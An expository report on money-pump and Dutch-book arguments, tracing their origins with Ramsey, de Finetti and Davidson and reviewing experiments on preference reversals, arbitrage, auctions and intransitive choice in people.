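# Money-Pump and Dutch-Book Experiments on People, Markets and Language Models

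## How a money pump and a Dutch book take money

A money pump is a sequence of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with its starting holdings but less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together lose the agent money whatever happens. The agent can be any person, firm or computer program that makes choices or states probabilities. The party on the other side of the trades is called the adversary.

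Philosophers and mathematicians devised both schemes between the 1920s and the 1950s as arguments about what rationality requires. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have since tested them on people, in markets and on language models, the programs that produce text in chatbots. Producing an actual loss in an experiment is harder than showing that a loss is possible, which is all the original arguments require, because a person or a model can break a rule of consistent choice or belief and still lose little or nothing in trade.

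### A cycle of preferences

Roughly, an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. The usual theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An agent with a preference cycle breaks this rule by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Preferences can form a cycle even when the reason for each one looks sensible on its own. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker choosing among cups with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). She cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

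Suppose she holds a voucher for cup A and $10 in cash, and will pay $1 to switch to any cup she prefers to her current one. The adversary holds vouchers for B and C and makes three offers.

| Swap | She gives | She receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

After one lap, she and the adversary hold the same vouchers they began with, but she has paid the adversary $3. The adversary can therefore start again. A second lap leaves her with $4 and a third with $1. On the tenth swap she spends her last dollar on C, which ends the pump.

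### Two tickets on tomorrow's rain

A Dutch book exploits an agent's degrees of belief. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The argument treats credences as betting prices. Under the convention in Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with credence p in a claim values a bet that pays S dollars if the claim is true, and nothing otherwise, at p times S. That is the agent's fair betting price, the most it would pay for the bet and the least it would sell it for. Someone with credence ½ that a coin will land heads values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents.

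Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. The adversary sells it one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it does not, for 60 cents each. The agent considers both prices fair. It pays $1.20 in total, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the adversary would instead buy both tickets from the agent for a total of 80 cents and collect the $1.

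The adversary needs no better weather forecast than the agent has. Its gain comes entirely from the fact that the two numbers do not add up to 1, as the laws of probability say the chances of rain and no rain must. (The same idea extends to any number of outcomes and to more tangled sets of claims, where finding the losing bets takes a proper calculation.)

Some Dutch books are harder to spot. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, a 2019 post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. The first claim cannot be true unless the second is. With those levels of confidence, he will buy a £100 bet on the first claim for £50 and sell a £100 bet on the second for £40. This leaves him £10 down at the start, and he can't win it back whatever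 the outcome. If Sarah turns out to be an astrophysicist but not a climate activist, he also owes £100.

### What the arguments were for

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the betting argument independently. Ramsey wrote his paper "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death at 26. De Finetti had a full exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. Both held that a probability is a particular person's degree of belief. Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that this view needed a way to measure belief and a reason why anyone's degrees of belief should obey the mathematics of probability.

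Betting offered an answer to both problems. Ramsey doubted that one could measure a belief by the strength of a feeling, since people hold their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling. He proposed looking at how far a person is prepared to act on a belief, which a bet expresses in numbers. On the second problem, the two men's result is that an agent's betting rates leave no opening for a Dutch book if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability. Both halves of the result are needed because, as Hájek points out, if even people who obeyed the axioms were open to sure losses, the threat of such losses would be no reason to obey.

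The money pump came later. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) wanted to state formal conditions that any rational pattern of preference must meet, as logic does for belief, without first settling what is valuable. In their example, a department head offers Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. The department head takes a bribe to move him from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to make him a full professor, then tells him that he would surely rather be an assistant professor.

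Davidson and colleagues used the bribes as an illustration, which they credited to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The argument they gave first involves no money. They said a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. So on their view a cycle would be a defect even if nobody ever made money from it.

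The name "Dutch book" was in print by 1955, and nobody is sure where it comes from. It is slightly confusing for anyone who knows racecourses, because in the philosophical argument the agent posts the odds, as a bookmaker would at a racecourse, and the "bookie" is whoever exploits them.

### Running the argument as an experiment

In an experiment on either scheme, someone elicits answers from the agent, uses them to choose offers, settles the trades and keeps the account. In a betting set-up that Gillies describes, for example, Ms A, a psychologist, asks Mr B to name a rate q for some event. She chooses the stake S only after he has named q. He pays her q times S, and she pays him S if the event happens. She may make S negative, which makes him the seller of the bet instead of the buyer.

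Mr B has to name his rate before he learns whether he will be buying or selling. If he knew he would be buying, he would name a low rate, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Not knowing pushes him toward the rate he believes in. The stake has to be small relative to his wealth, so that fear of ruin doesn't affect his answer, but large enough for him to think about it. Even then, the price may reflect something other than belief. Hájek mentions a person who needs $1 for the bus home and will gamble at poor odds to get it. That person's prices could be inconsistent even though the beliefs behind them are consistent.

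An experimenter can elicit preferences by asking the agent which of two things it prefers, watching which it takes, or measuring how much it will pay or how long it will work for each. These methods can give different results, so a preference cycle found with one may not appear in the agent's behavior under another.

Gustafsson argues that a convincing money-pump argument must let the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. An experimenter who conceals the coming offers may well extract money, but this is weaker evidence of irrationality than if the agent had known the whole set-up.

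Results can depend on settlement and accounting. After a single swap, the coffee drinker is a dollar poorer and holds a cup she prefers to the one she had. Anyone who pays for an upgrade is in that position, and it would be odd to call it a loss. She has spent money for nothing only once she is back at cup A. Likewise, an agent that buys the rain ticket and then declines the other one has made an ordinary bet, which may lose its 60 cents through bad luck.

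### Violation, computed loss and realized loss

Three different findings can come out of such work, and it is easy to report one in words that suggest another.

A static violation is an inconsistency that someone finds by comparing an agent's separate answers or choices. For example, an agent might give a probability of 0.6 for rain on one line of a questionnaire and 0.6 for no rain on another. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, but the agent loses no money because no trade takes place.

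A computed loss is what an adversary would earn if the agent traded at its stated prices or probabilities. For the rain answers, it is 20 cents on a pair of $1 tickets. The figure measures how inconsistent the two answers are, but its size in dollars depends on the stakes and number of trades that the person doing the calculation assumes. The same answers yield $200 if the tickets pay $1,000. The coffee drinker's three preferences yield $3 for one lap at $1 per trade, and $300 for a hundred laps if the drinker has enough money to pay for them.

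A realized loss is what the agent gives up in trades that it accepts and that the parties settle. The agent may avoid this loss if, when offered the second ticket, it notices that it already holds the first and refuses. In the sense that matters for experiments, exploitability is the realized loss that a specified adversary can cause under specified rules of trade. It therefore depends on both the agent and the adversary, and cannot be determined from the agent's answers alone.

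Philosophers found the gap between the second and the third independently. Hájek collects the objections to taking the Dutch book literally: there may be no bookie, and an agent who sees one coming can refuse every bet. These are serious objections to the argument that incoherent beliefs are irrational because they lose money. An experimenter can treat them as hypotheses and test them by offering the bets.

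Conversely, an agent can go round a circle of trades and pay at each step without ever having cyclic preferences. Davidson and colleagues noticed this about Mr. S. He makes his choices at different times, and each might come from a ranking that was transitive at that moment. They therefore treated preference as a lasting disposition and particular choices as only evidence of it. Mr. S would still have lost money if he had changed his mind between offers, but they said they would reconsider their verdict on learning this.

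### From a violation to a loss

For a static violation to end in a realized loss, several conditions have to hold together.

- The inconsistency persists. If the agent's preferences or credences shift between the questions and the trades, the adversary is working from an out-of-date map.
- It is strong enough to cover the fee. An agent that prefers C to A by a hair will not pay a dollar for the difference.
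- The adversary can find it. It must learn which items form the cycle, or which probabilities fail to fit together, from questions it is able to ask.
- The agent will trade on its answers. It must accept real offers at the prices or preferences it stated.
- The agent neither foresees the chain nor remembers earlier trades. Each offer has to look to it like the only one.

In theory, most of these conditions are easy to meet. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay some amount, perhaps a minimal one, to get it. This is enough for the theoretical argument, which works with any fee above zero, but it helps much less in an experiment where the fee is fixed in advance. The coffee drinker might pay only a cent to avoid a lump of sugar she cannot taste. A pump that charges $1 per trade would then stop, while one that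 charges a cent would take three cents from her each cycle.

Finding the inconsistency is trivial with three cups, but with 100 items there are 4,950 pairs to ask about and 161,700 triples. The answers may change before the adversary has asked about every pair.

The M-Phi post objects most strongly to the condition that an agent trades on its answers, and it supports the objection with a calculation. In its example, exactly one of 1,000 outcomes will occur, and the agent's credence in each is 1/1,001. The credences add up to slightly less than 1, so an adversary can make a sure profit by buying a ticket on every outcome from the agent. But suppose each credence has only a 99% chance of producing the sale it should, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 sales go through is then 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If even one sale fails, the adversary still has a very good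 bet but could lose money.

The example is extreme. With the same 99% reliability, the two-ticket rain book succeeds 98% of the time and a three-swap lap 97% of the time, so unreliable trading protects an agent mainly against long chains. These figures also assume that each trade fails independently, but a person who is wary of one strange offer is probably wary of the next. An agent can also avoid a loss by refusing only certain kinds of trade. Joachim keeps his money if he will buy bets at his stated credences but will not sell them, because every book against him requires him to sell a bet that Sarah is an astrophysicist.

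An agent who looks ahead can avoid the simple three-swap pump, as Gustafsson grants, though he constructs other pumps that work on such agents. Remembering earlier swaps can also protect an agent, and it takes less reasoning. After three swaps, the coffee drinker has her original voucher back and is three dollars poorer, and noticing this may be enough for her to decline the fourth.

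## Money pumps run on people who show preference reversals

An experimenter who wants to run a money pump on people needs an inconsistency that many of them share and that is still present when trading starts. The best-known candidate is preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Two psychologists predicted it before anyone had observed it, and the economists who first set out to discredit it confirmed it instead. Other researchers have since used it to build money pumps.

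### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Each pair of gambles has a P-bet, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, and a D-bet, which offers a low chance of a large one. (The D stands for "dollar", since most papers write "$ bet".) In one pair from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), the P-bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the D-bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average value, $3.95 for the P-bet and $3.94 for the D-bet.

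Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that people choose between gambles mainly by the probabilities but price them mainly by the amounts of money. If so, many people should choose the P-bet and then ask more for the D-bet. Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward for the chance of losing. A P-bet's prize is nearly certain, so its price needs little adjustment, but a D-bet's price needs a lot, and people stop too soon. Choosing between two bets has no such obvious starting point. One student, L. H., said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when bidding.

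Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. In each, students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced every bet separately. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. In the second, students named the most they would pay to play each bet. Neither experiment involved real gambling. In the third, 14 students took part one at a time and made each decision three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. They then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings of between 80 cents and $8.

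The bets were for real money, and the experimenters wanted students to do best by naming their true prices. After a student named the lowest amount he would accept for a bet, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the offered amount, and otherwise he played it. Asking too much could make him miss an offer he would have liked, and asking too little could make him sell for less than the bet was worth to him. Many later experiments use this method. The student only ever sells in it, which matters for the pump.

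Lichtenstein and Slovic then moved the game to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; journal version 1973). A professional dealer ran it, and the players bet their own money. Forty-four people, seven of them dealers, completed 53 games of one to four hours each. Nobody chose the $1 or $5 chips, and most played for 5 cents a chip, but one game ended with a win of $83.50 and another with a loss of $82.75.

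The table gives the share of P-bet choices after which the same person priced the D-bet higher, and the share of D-bet choices after which the person priced the P-bet higher.

| Subjects | Stakes | Price requested | Chose P, priced D higher | Chose D, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Imaginary | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Imaginary | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Real, up to $8 | Selling | 56% | 11% |
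| 44 casino players | Their own money | Selling | 81% | 10% |

The mismatches run mostly in one direction, whereas careless answers should produce them in both. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that unreliable answering alone could not explain their figures. However, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz argue in *Preference Reversals* that stable preferences plus random error are enough to explain reversals when people are paid in a way that rewards honest prices.

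The casino players also faced unfavorable bets, which they had to either play or pay the dealer to take away. These bets test whether people ask high prices out of habit or because they would rather play a bet than sell it. Either tendency would work against the predicted pattern on an unfavorable bet. Yet in 76% of the 112 cases where a player chose the D-bet as the less bad of the two, the player still put a worse price on it than on the P-bet, as predicted.

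Economists were slower to accept the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that subjects had too little reason to think carefully, or that winnings from early bets changed their attitude to later ones. Their experiment, as described in Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003), controlled for both. They paid one group a flat $7 and let another play or sell the bets for real, with one task drawn at random at the end to determine payment. Reversals followed 56% of P-bet choices in the flat-pay group and 70% in the group with money at stake. The rate also barely changed when they asked subjects what sum of cash would be as good as the bet, rather than for a selling price, which should have removed any instinct to haggle.

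Other skeptics reduced the rate somewhat. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes and had subjects compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs. They found reversals after 45% of P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Reilly put $4 on each subject's desk at the start so that losses would feel real. He also found fewer reversals when he told subjects the average value of each bet. According to Braga's review, none of these changes eliminated the pattern.

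### Three steps, and the price that has to work both ways

The violations described so far are static. Suppose a subject chose the P-bet over the D-bet but priced the P-bet at $4 and the D-bet at $7. The pump then has three steps.

1. The experimenter sells him the D-bet for $7.
2. He swaps it for the P-bet, which he has said he would rather play.
3. The experimenter buys the P-bet back for $4.

He again holds no bet and is $3 poorer. Nobody has played a gamble, so the loss is not due to luck.

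Lichtenstein and Slovic used this pump as an argument at the end of their third experiment, when they interviewed 11 students who had shown reversals and urged them to make their answers consistent. Six changed something after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing about the pump, and two refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

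Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of one interview. The student had priced a D-bet at 550 points and a P-bet at 400, but had chosen the P-bet all three times. Lichtenstein talked him through one round of the money pump. He agreed that it was reasonable to pay her 550 points for the D-bet and that he would rather have the P-bet, then said, "I'm losing money." She bought the P-bet back for 401 points, one more than his price. He was down 149 points and asked how many times they were going to do this.

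The 149-point loss is calculated from trades the student agreed to in conversation, as an illustration. He noticed the problem halfway through the cycle, so he might not have completed a second one in a real money pump.

He also agreed rather easily to the first step, which was to pay 550 points for the D-bet. He had named 550 points as the least he would take to give the bet up, but people usually ask more to part with something than they would pay to acquire it. Economists call these two amounts willingness to accept and willingness to pay.

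On each lap, the subject loses his buying price for the D-bet minus his selling price for the P-bet. The subject who asks $7 for the D-bet and $4 for the P-bet loses $1 a lap if he would pay at most $5 for the D-bet. If he would pay at most $3.50, the experimenter loses 50 cents a lap and has no reason to continue. The subject still shows a preference reversal, because his selling prices are the same.

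Lichtenstein and Slovic's averages suggest that the gap between buying and selling prices can eliminate most of the profit. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for D-bets and 7 cents below it for P-bets. Since the bets in each pair had nearly equal expected values, a pump that treated both selling prices as binding would make around $3.60 a lap. But in the second experiment, buying prices for D-bets averaged within a few cents of expected value. If the subjects in the first experiment had been willing to pay no more than that, a typical lap would have earned almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the second experiment used other students and generally smaller bets, and a pump might still have made money from some individuals even if it made almost none on average.

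An experimenter can close this gap by making every stated price binding in both directions, so that a subject who says $7 may have to either buy or sell at $7. The subject must then name a price without knowing which side of the trade he will be on, as Mr B did when he named a betting rate to Ms A. This rule makes the pump work, but it also removes a protection that people have in ordinary trade, where nobody has to buy a thing at the price they would sell it for.

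### Experiments that enforced the trades

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, brought the money pump into the laboratory. Arbitrage means profiting from inconsistent prices. Braga notes that they focused on the total number of inconsistencies, whereas he and several others think the challenge to economic theory lies in the excess of one kind over the other. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If arbitrage lowered the price of D-bets until mistakes were equally common in both directions, the excess would disappear, but subjects might still make as many mistakes as before.

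Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made any subject whose choices and prices were inconsistent go through a losing cycle of trades. According to the summary by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, subjects who repeated the same tasks, and were pumped each time they reversed, quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. More interestingly, these subjects also avoided being pumped when Chu and Chu gave them new pairs of bets.

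The subjects in this experiment lost money under a rule that automatically turned their answers into trades. They could not turn down the D-bet if they decided that $7 was too much to pay for it. They could avoid further losses only by changing their answers, so we would expect reversals to fall even among people who would never have accepted the first trade. The experiment therefore measures how people answer when inconsistent answers lose them money, whereas exploitability depends on how much they lose when they are free to refuse each offer.

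In a later study, *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) exposed people to money pumps in one setting and looked for effects in another where no one could pump them. The second setting included hypothetical choices and lotteries over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Reversals fell in both settings. People became consistent by lowering their stated values, and Loomes and colleagues report that the main effect was on the price of the D-bet.

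In a 2007 experiment, which Loomes and colleagues also describe, Cherry and Shogren taught subjects about money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money from them, and found the same effects. Subjects who had been through a real or made-up pump also went on to put lower values on long-shot lotteries that were not part of any pair.

This makes it doubtful that subjects learn from the pain of losing money. They seem to learn a good deal just from seeing where their answers lead. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* supports this view. When experimenters played out the gambles without paying anyone, subjects' answers moved closer to what stable preferences with random errors would produce.

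### Auctions with nobody running a pump

Shogren (2008) concludes from this line of work that people become more rational when the people or institutions around them reward rational choices and punish irrational ones. If he is right, an ordinary market might make inconsistent traders more rational even if no one sets out to exploit them.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people state their prices in five rounds of a second-price selling auction, where the person with the lowest asking price sells and receives the second-lowest asking price. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds, asking prices were generally consistent with choices, and the two kinds of mismatch were about equally common. Subjects who named their prices individually, against a random offer, had similar results at first but different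 results by the end.

The market seems to have had the same effect as the money pump, but Loomes and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call shaping. People who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their asking price toward the last market price. In a second-price selling auction with more than three sellers, that price is always below the median asking price, so imitation lowers asking prices. It lowers the D-bet's price more, because people are less sure what a bet with a large prize is worth. Reversals then become rarer even though nobody has corrected a mistake. Cox and Grether's data fit this account, since their subjects' asking prices followed earlier market prices.

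Loomes and colleagues therefore ran auctions that set the market price at the median of the group's figures, so that imitation would not pull prices systematically in one direction. Their 175 students traded in groups of five or seven. The D-bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and the students chose between the two bets at the end.

In the first round of selling, 49 students chose the P-bet but asked more for the D-bet, and 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round, the figures were 42 and 19. The gap between the two kinds of reversal had narrowed, but the total had risen from 59 to 61. When Loomes and colleagues used buying prices, the figures barely changed, going from 39 and 10 at the start to 41 and 12 at the end.

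The same students did narrow the gap between their buying and selling prices as they gained experience. That gap protects a person from the first step of the pump, so a market that shrinks it without removing reversals could make some people easier to exploit. Nobody in this experiment tried to exploit the students, so this is untested.

Loomes and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about everyday behavior from the arbitrage experiments. They point out that outside the laboratory, people meet open money pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and probably escape those through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. These habits protect people's money without making their preferences more consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic had similarly argued in 1971 that rough methods of pricing save effort and may work nearly as well as careful ones, provided the world is not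 designed to exploit them.

### Lower prices or different preferences

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found in 2009 that experience can create new mismatches between choices and prices, whereas it should reduce mismatches of both kinds if it simply taught people to be rational. *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Kim and Hoffman, 2018) describes the 2009 result. When subjects saw each bet played out after every round of decisions, those who chose the D-bet began to price it below the P-bet. This opposite reversal, rare in nearly every earlier experiment, became more common. Kim and Hoffman suggest that seeing a D-bet lose may affect people more when they own it, as they do in a selling task. That would lower its price without making it less attractive as a choice.

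Kim and Hoffman instead had 42 people watch each bet played ten times before making any decisions, while a control group of 35 did not watch. Among those who chose the P-bet and gave the two bets different prices, 9 of 16 in the control group priced the D-bet higher, compared with 7 of 26 who had watched. The opposite reversal did not become more common. So the form of the experience matters, although these groups are small.

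Prices can also be consistent with choices and still be unreasonable. Subjects who had watched and then chosen the P-bet asked an average of $5.16 for it and $4.41 for the D-bet, which fits their choice. But the P-bet could never pay more than $4, so anyone who asked more than that would turn down a sure sum larger than the most the bet could pay. Many of these subjects had apparently misunderstood what a selling price was for.

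In the arbitrage experiments, the change came mostly from lower prices for the D-bet. This is weak evidence that the subjects' preferences stayed the same and only their prices moved, because there was hardly anything else they could adjust. A person can remove a reversal by lowering the price of the D-bet, raising the price of the P-bet, or switching the choice. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript had already priced his P-bet at 400 points, the most it could win, and was sure he would be happier playing it, so all he could change was his 550-point price for the D-bet.

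He would not say the lower figure was his true price, though. He would have to bring it down to 399, which he said he might do "Just to make myself look rational", but he would not really be willing to part with the bet for that. If he is right about himself, lowering the price would protect him from the pump, but under the random-offer rule he would then have to accept an offer of 450 points for a bet he valued at 550.

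He may be wrong about himself. His D-bet is worth 385 points on average, but he priced it at 550 by taking about a third of the prize and ignoring the two-in-three chance of losing 150 points. If the high price came from that shortcut, lowering it corrects a mistake and doesn't require any change in his preference for the P-bet.

The spillover results are evidence against pure defense, because Cherry and colleagues' subjects kept their prices low even in hypothetical tasks, where a high price could not lose them money. But subjects would also have done this if they had learned a rule of thumb such as "don't pay much for long shots" and applied it everywhere, including to bets they had not overpriced. Cherry and Shogren found that values also fell for long shots outside any pair, which fits either account.

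A direct choice could show whether the student's preference has changed or he has only learned to give a safer answer. After he cuts his price for the D-bet to 399 points, the experimenter could offer him either the bet or 450 points for certain. Taking the points would mean that the lower price reflects what he wants, but if he takes the bet, his preference hasn't changed.

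## Why noisy choosers show cycles but are hard to pump

In a preference reversal, a person's choice conflicts with the prices they give. The coffee drinker's pump needs only a cycle of choices, and Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported producing such cycles in the laboratory. Many later writers took this as proof that people's preferences can be cyclic, but cycles can also appear just because people give different answers when they face the same choice twice. An adversary can take some money from a person whose cycles come from this noise, but much less than from someone with a stable preference cycle.

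### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky gave students five gambles, each offering a prize or nothing. Gamble a had a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by one in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e had an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and choose the bigger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e for its better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

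Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices leaned toward cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember. Student 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Student 4 explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close together and the higher probability when they were far apart. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and the cycles were statistically significant for five by Tversky's test.

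The effect depends on how closely the gambles are spaced. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set, but only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in the chance of winning. These violations are also static, since the students played one randomly drawn choice for money and nobody offered them a trade. Tversky mentioned the money pump only to argue that transitivity matters. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

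### Two rules for people who vary

Someone who picks a over b 75% of the time also picks b over a 25% of the time, so it isn't obvious what that person prefers. Tversky said that a person prefers x to y if he chooses x more than half the time. Writing P(x,y) for the probability of choosing x over y, this turns transitivity into a rule called weak stochastic transitivity:

If P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½.

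He thought that inconsistency alone could not account for violations of this rule. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows that it can, using the example of a student who meets his advisor three times a week. Given two places to choose from, the advisor picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day, so on any given day she ranks the three places consistently. The cycle appears only when the student combines her choices across days, just as three voters with consistent rankings can produce a circular majority (the Condorcet paradox).

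Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different rule, the triangle inequality, which has to hold for every three options:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

Any single ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. If a person's rankings change but each one is transitive, P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) can't exceed 1. The advisor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. A second advisor picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop only 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but his sum is 1.1. No mixture of rankings could produce his choices, because any mixture that matched the first two percentages would put the alumni center above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

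The two rules lead to different conclusions about Tversky's student 1, who plainly breaks weak stochastic transitivity. The student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, so changing but transitive rankings would put a above e at least 30% of the time, or 6 times in 20. The student chose a over e 3 times in 20, only three choices too few. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the triangle inequalities together and found that the student's departure from them could easily be due to chance (p = .34). Only one of the eight students broke the inequalities significantly. Even under Tversky's own rule, the evidence against transitivity is weaker than he thought. Iverson and Falmagne reran his test in 1985 with the correct statistical distribution, and only one student's violation remained significant.

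Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets: an updated version of Tversky's, a set whose gambles had equal average values, and one with prizes such as movie rentals. This produced 54 sets of choices, one per student for each set of gambles. Every inequality held exactly in 23 of them. Only two broke the inequalities significantly, which is no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% level. But both came from the same person, who may have had cyclic preferences.

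They also counted the cycles in each person's choices, taking one round at a time. The person who failed the test had 29 cycles in one set of gambles and 46 in another, while the people who passed had from 0 to 55. Someone tossing a coin for every choice would average 50. A count of cycles is therefore very weak evidence of whether a person has a cyclic preference. Tversky had pointed out that, with many options, even a person who cycles as often as logically possible does so in only about a quarter of all triples, the same proportion as a coin-tosser.

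Passing the triangle inequalities doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive either. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines a person who makes the same three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 all three preferences are reversed. Every round is a cycle, yet the averages satisfy the inequality, since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98, below the limit of 1. Birnbaum proposes looking at the whole pattern in each round, and asking each question twice per round to measure how often people make mistakes. Nobody can now do this for Tversky's students, because only the averages survive. Still, Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity is weak.

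Better evidence for real cycles may come from lotteries that give people a reason to cycle. Suppose that one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, a second pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7. The first has a 5-in-9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of beating the third, and the third has the same chance of beating the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery with the better chance of paying more will cycle every time. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries inspired by this paradox. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference, even after considering whether noisy but transitive choice could explain them.

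### How often noise alone makes a cycle

The opposite case is a random-utility chooser, an agent whose choices follow stable values plus random variation. People often behave roughly like this. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. One man never took the gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always took it at 16 cents. For prizes in between, his acceptance rate rose with the prize, from 7% to 93%.

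A common formula for such a chooser, the logit, makes the probability of picking x over y

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)),

where u is the value of an item and s is the size of the noise. An item that is better by one noise unit wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by two units wins 88% of the time. The better item always wins more than half the time, so this agent never breaks weak stochastic transitivity. It can still produce a cycle when it makes each choice only once. The cycle rates below for this formula are the report's own arithmetic and come from none of the studies.

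If A, B and C are equally valuable and each choice has its own independent noise, every choice is a coin toss. Three choices then have eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. If the values are 2, 1 and 0 and the noise unit is 1, the agent picks A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C 73.1% and C over A 11.9%. It makes all three of these choices, which form a cycle, 6.4% of the time. The opposite cycle (B over A, C over B and A over C) is equally likely, so a cycle appears about 12.7% of the time in total.

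In the logit, the two directions around a cycle are equally likely whatever the values of the options, because the odds of picking x over y depend only on the difference between their values, and these differences add up to zero around any loop. An adversary that sees this agent go around a cycle once therefore learns nothing about which way to trade next.

If the agent instead draws its noise once and uses the same three noisy values for all its choices, it never shows a cycle, because numbers have an order. The advisor does this when she answers all her questions from the same classroom.

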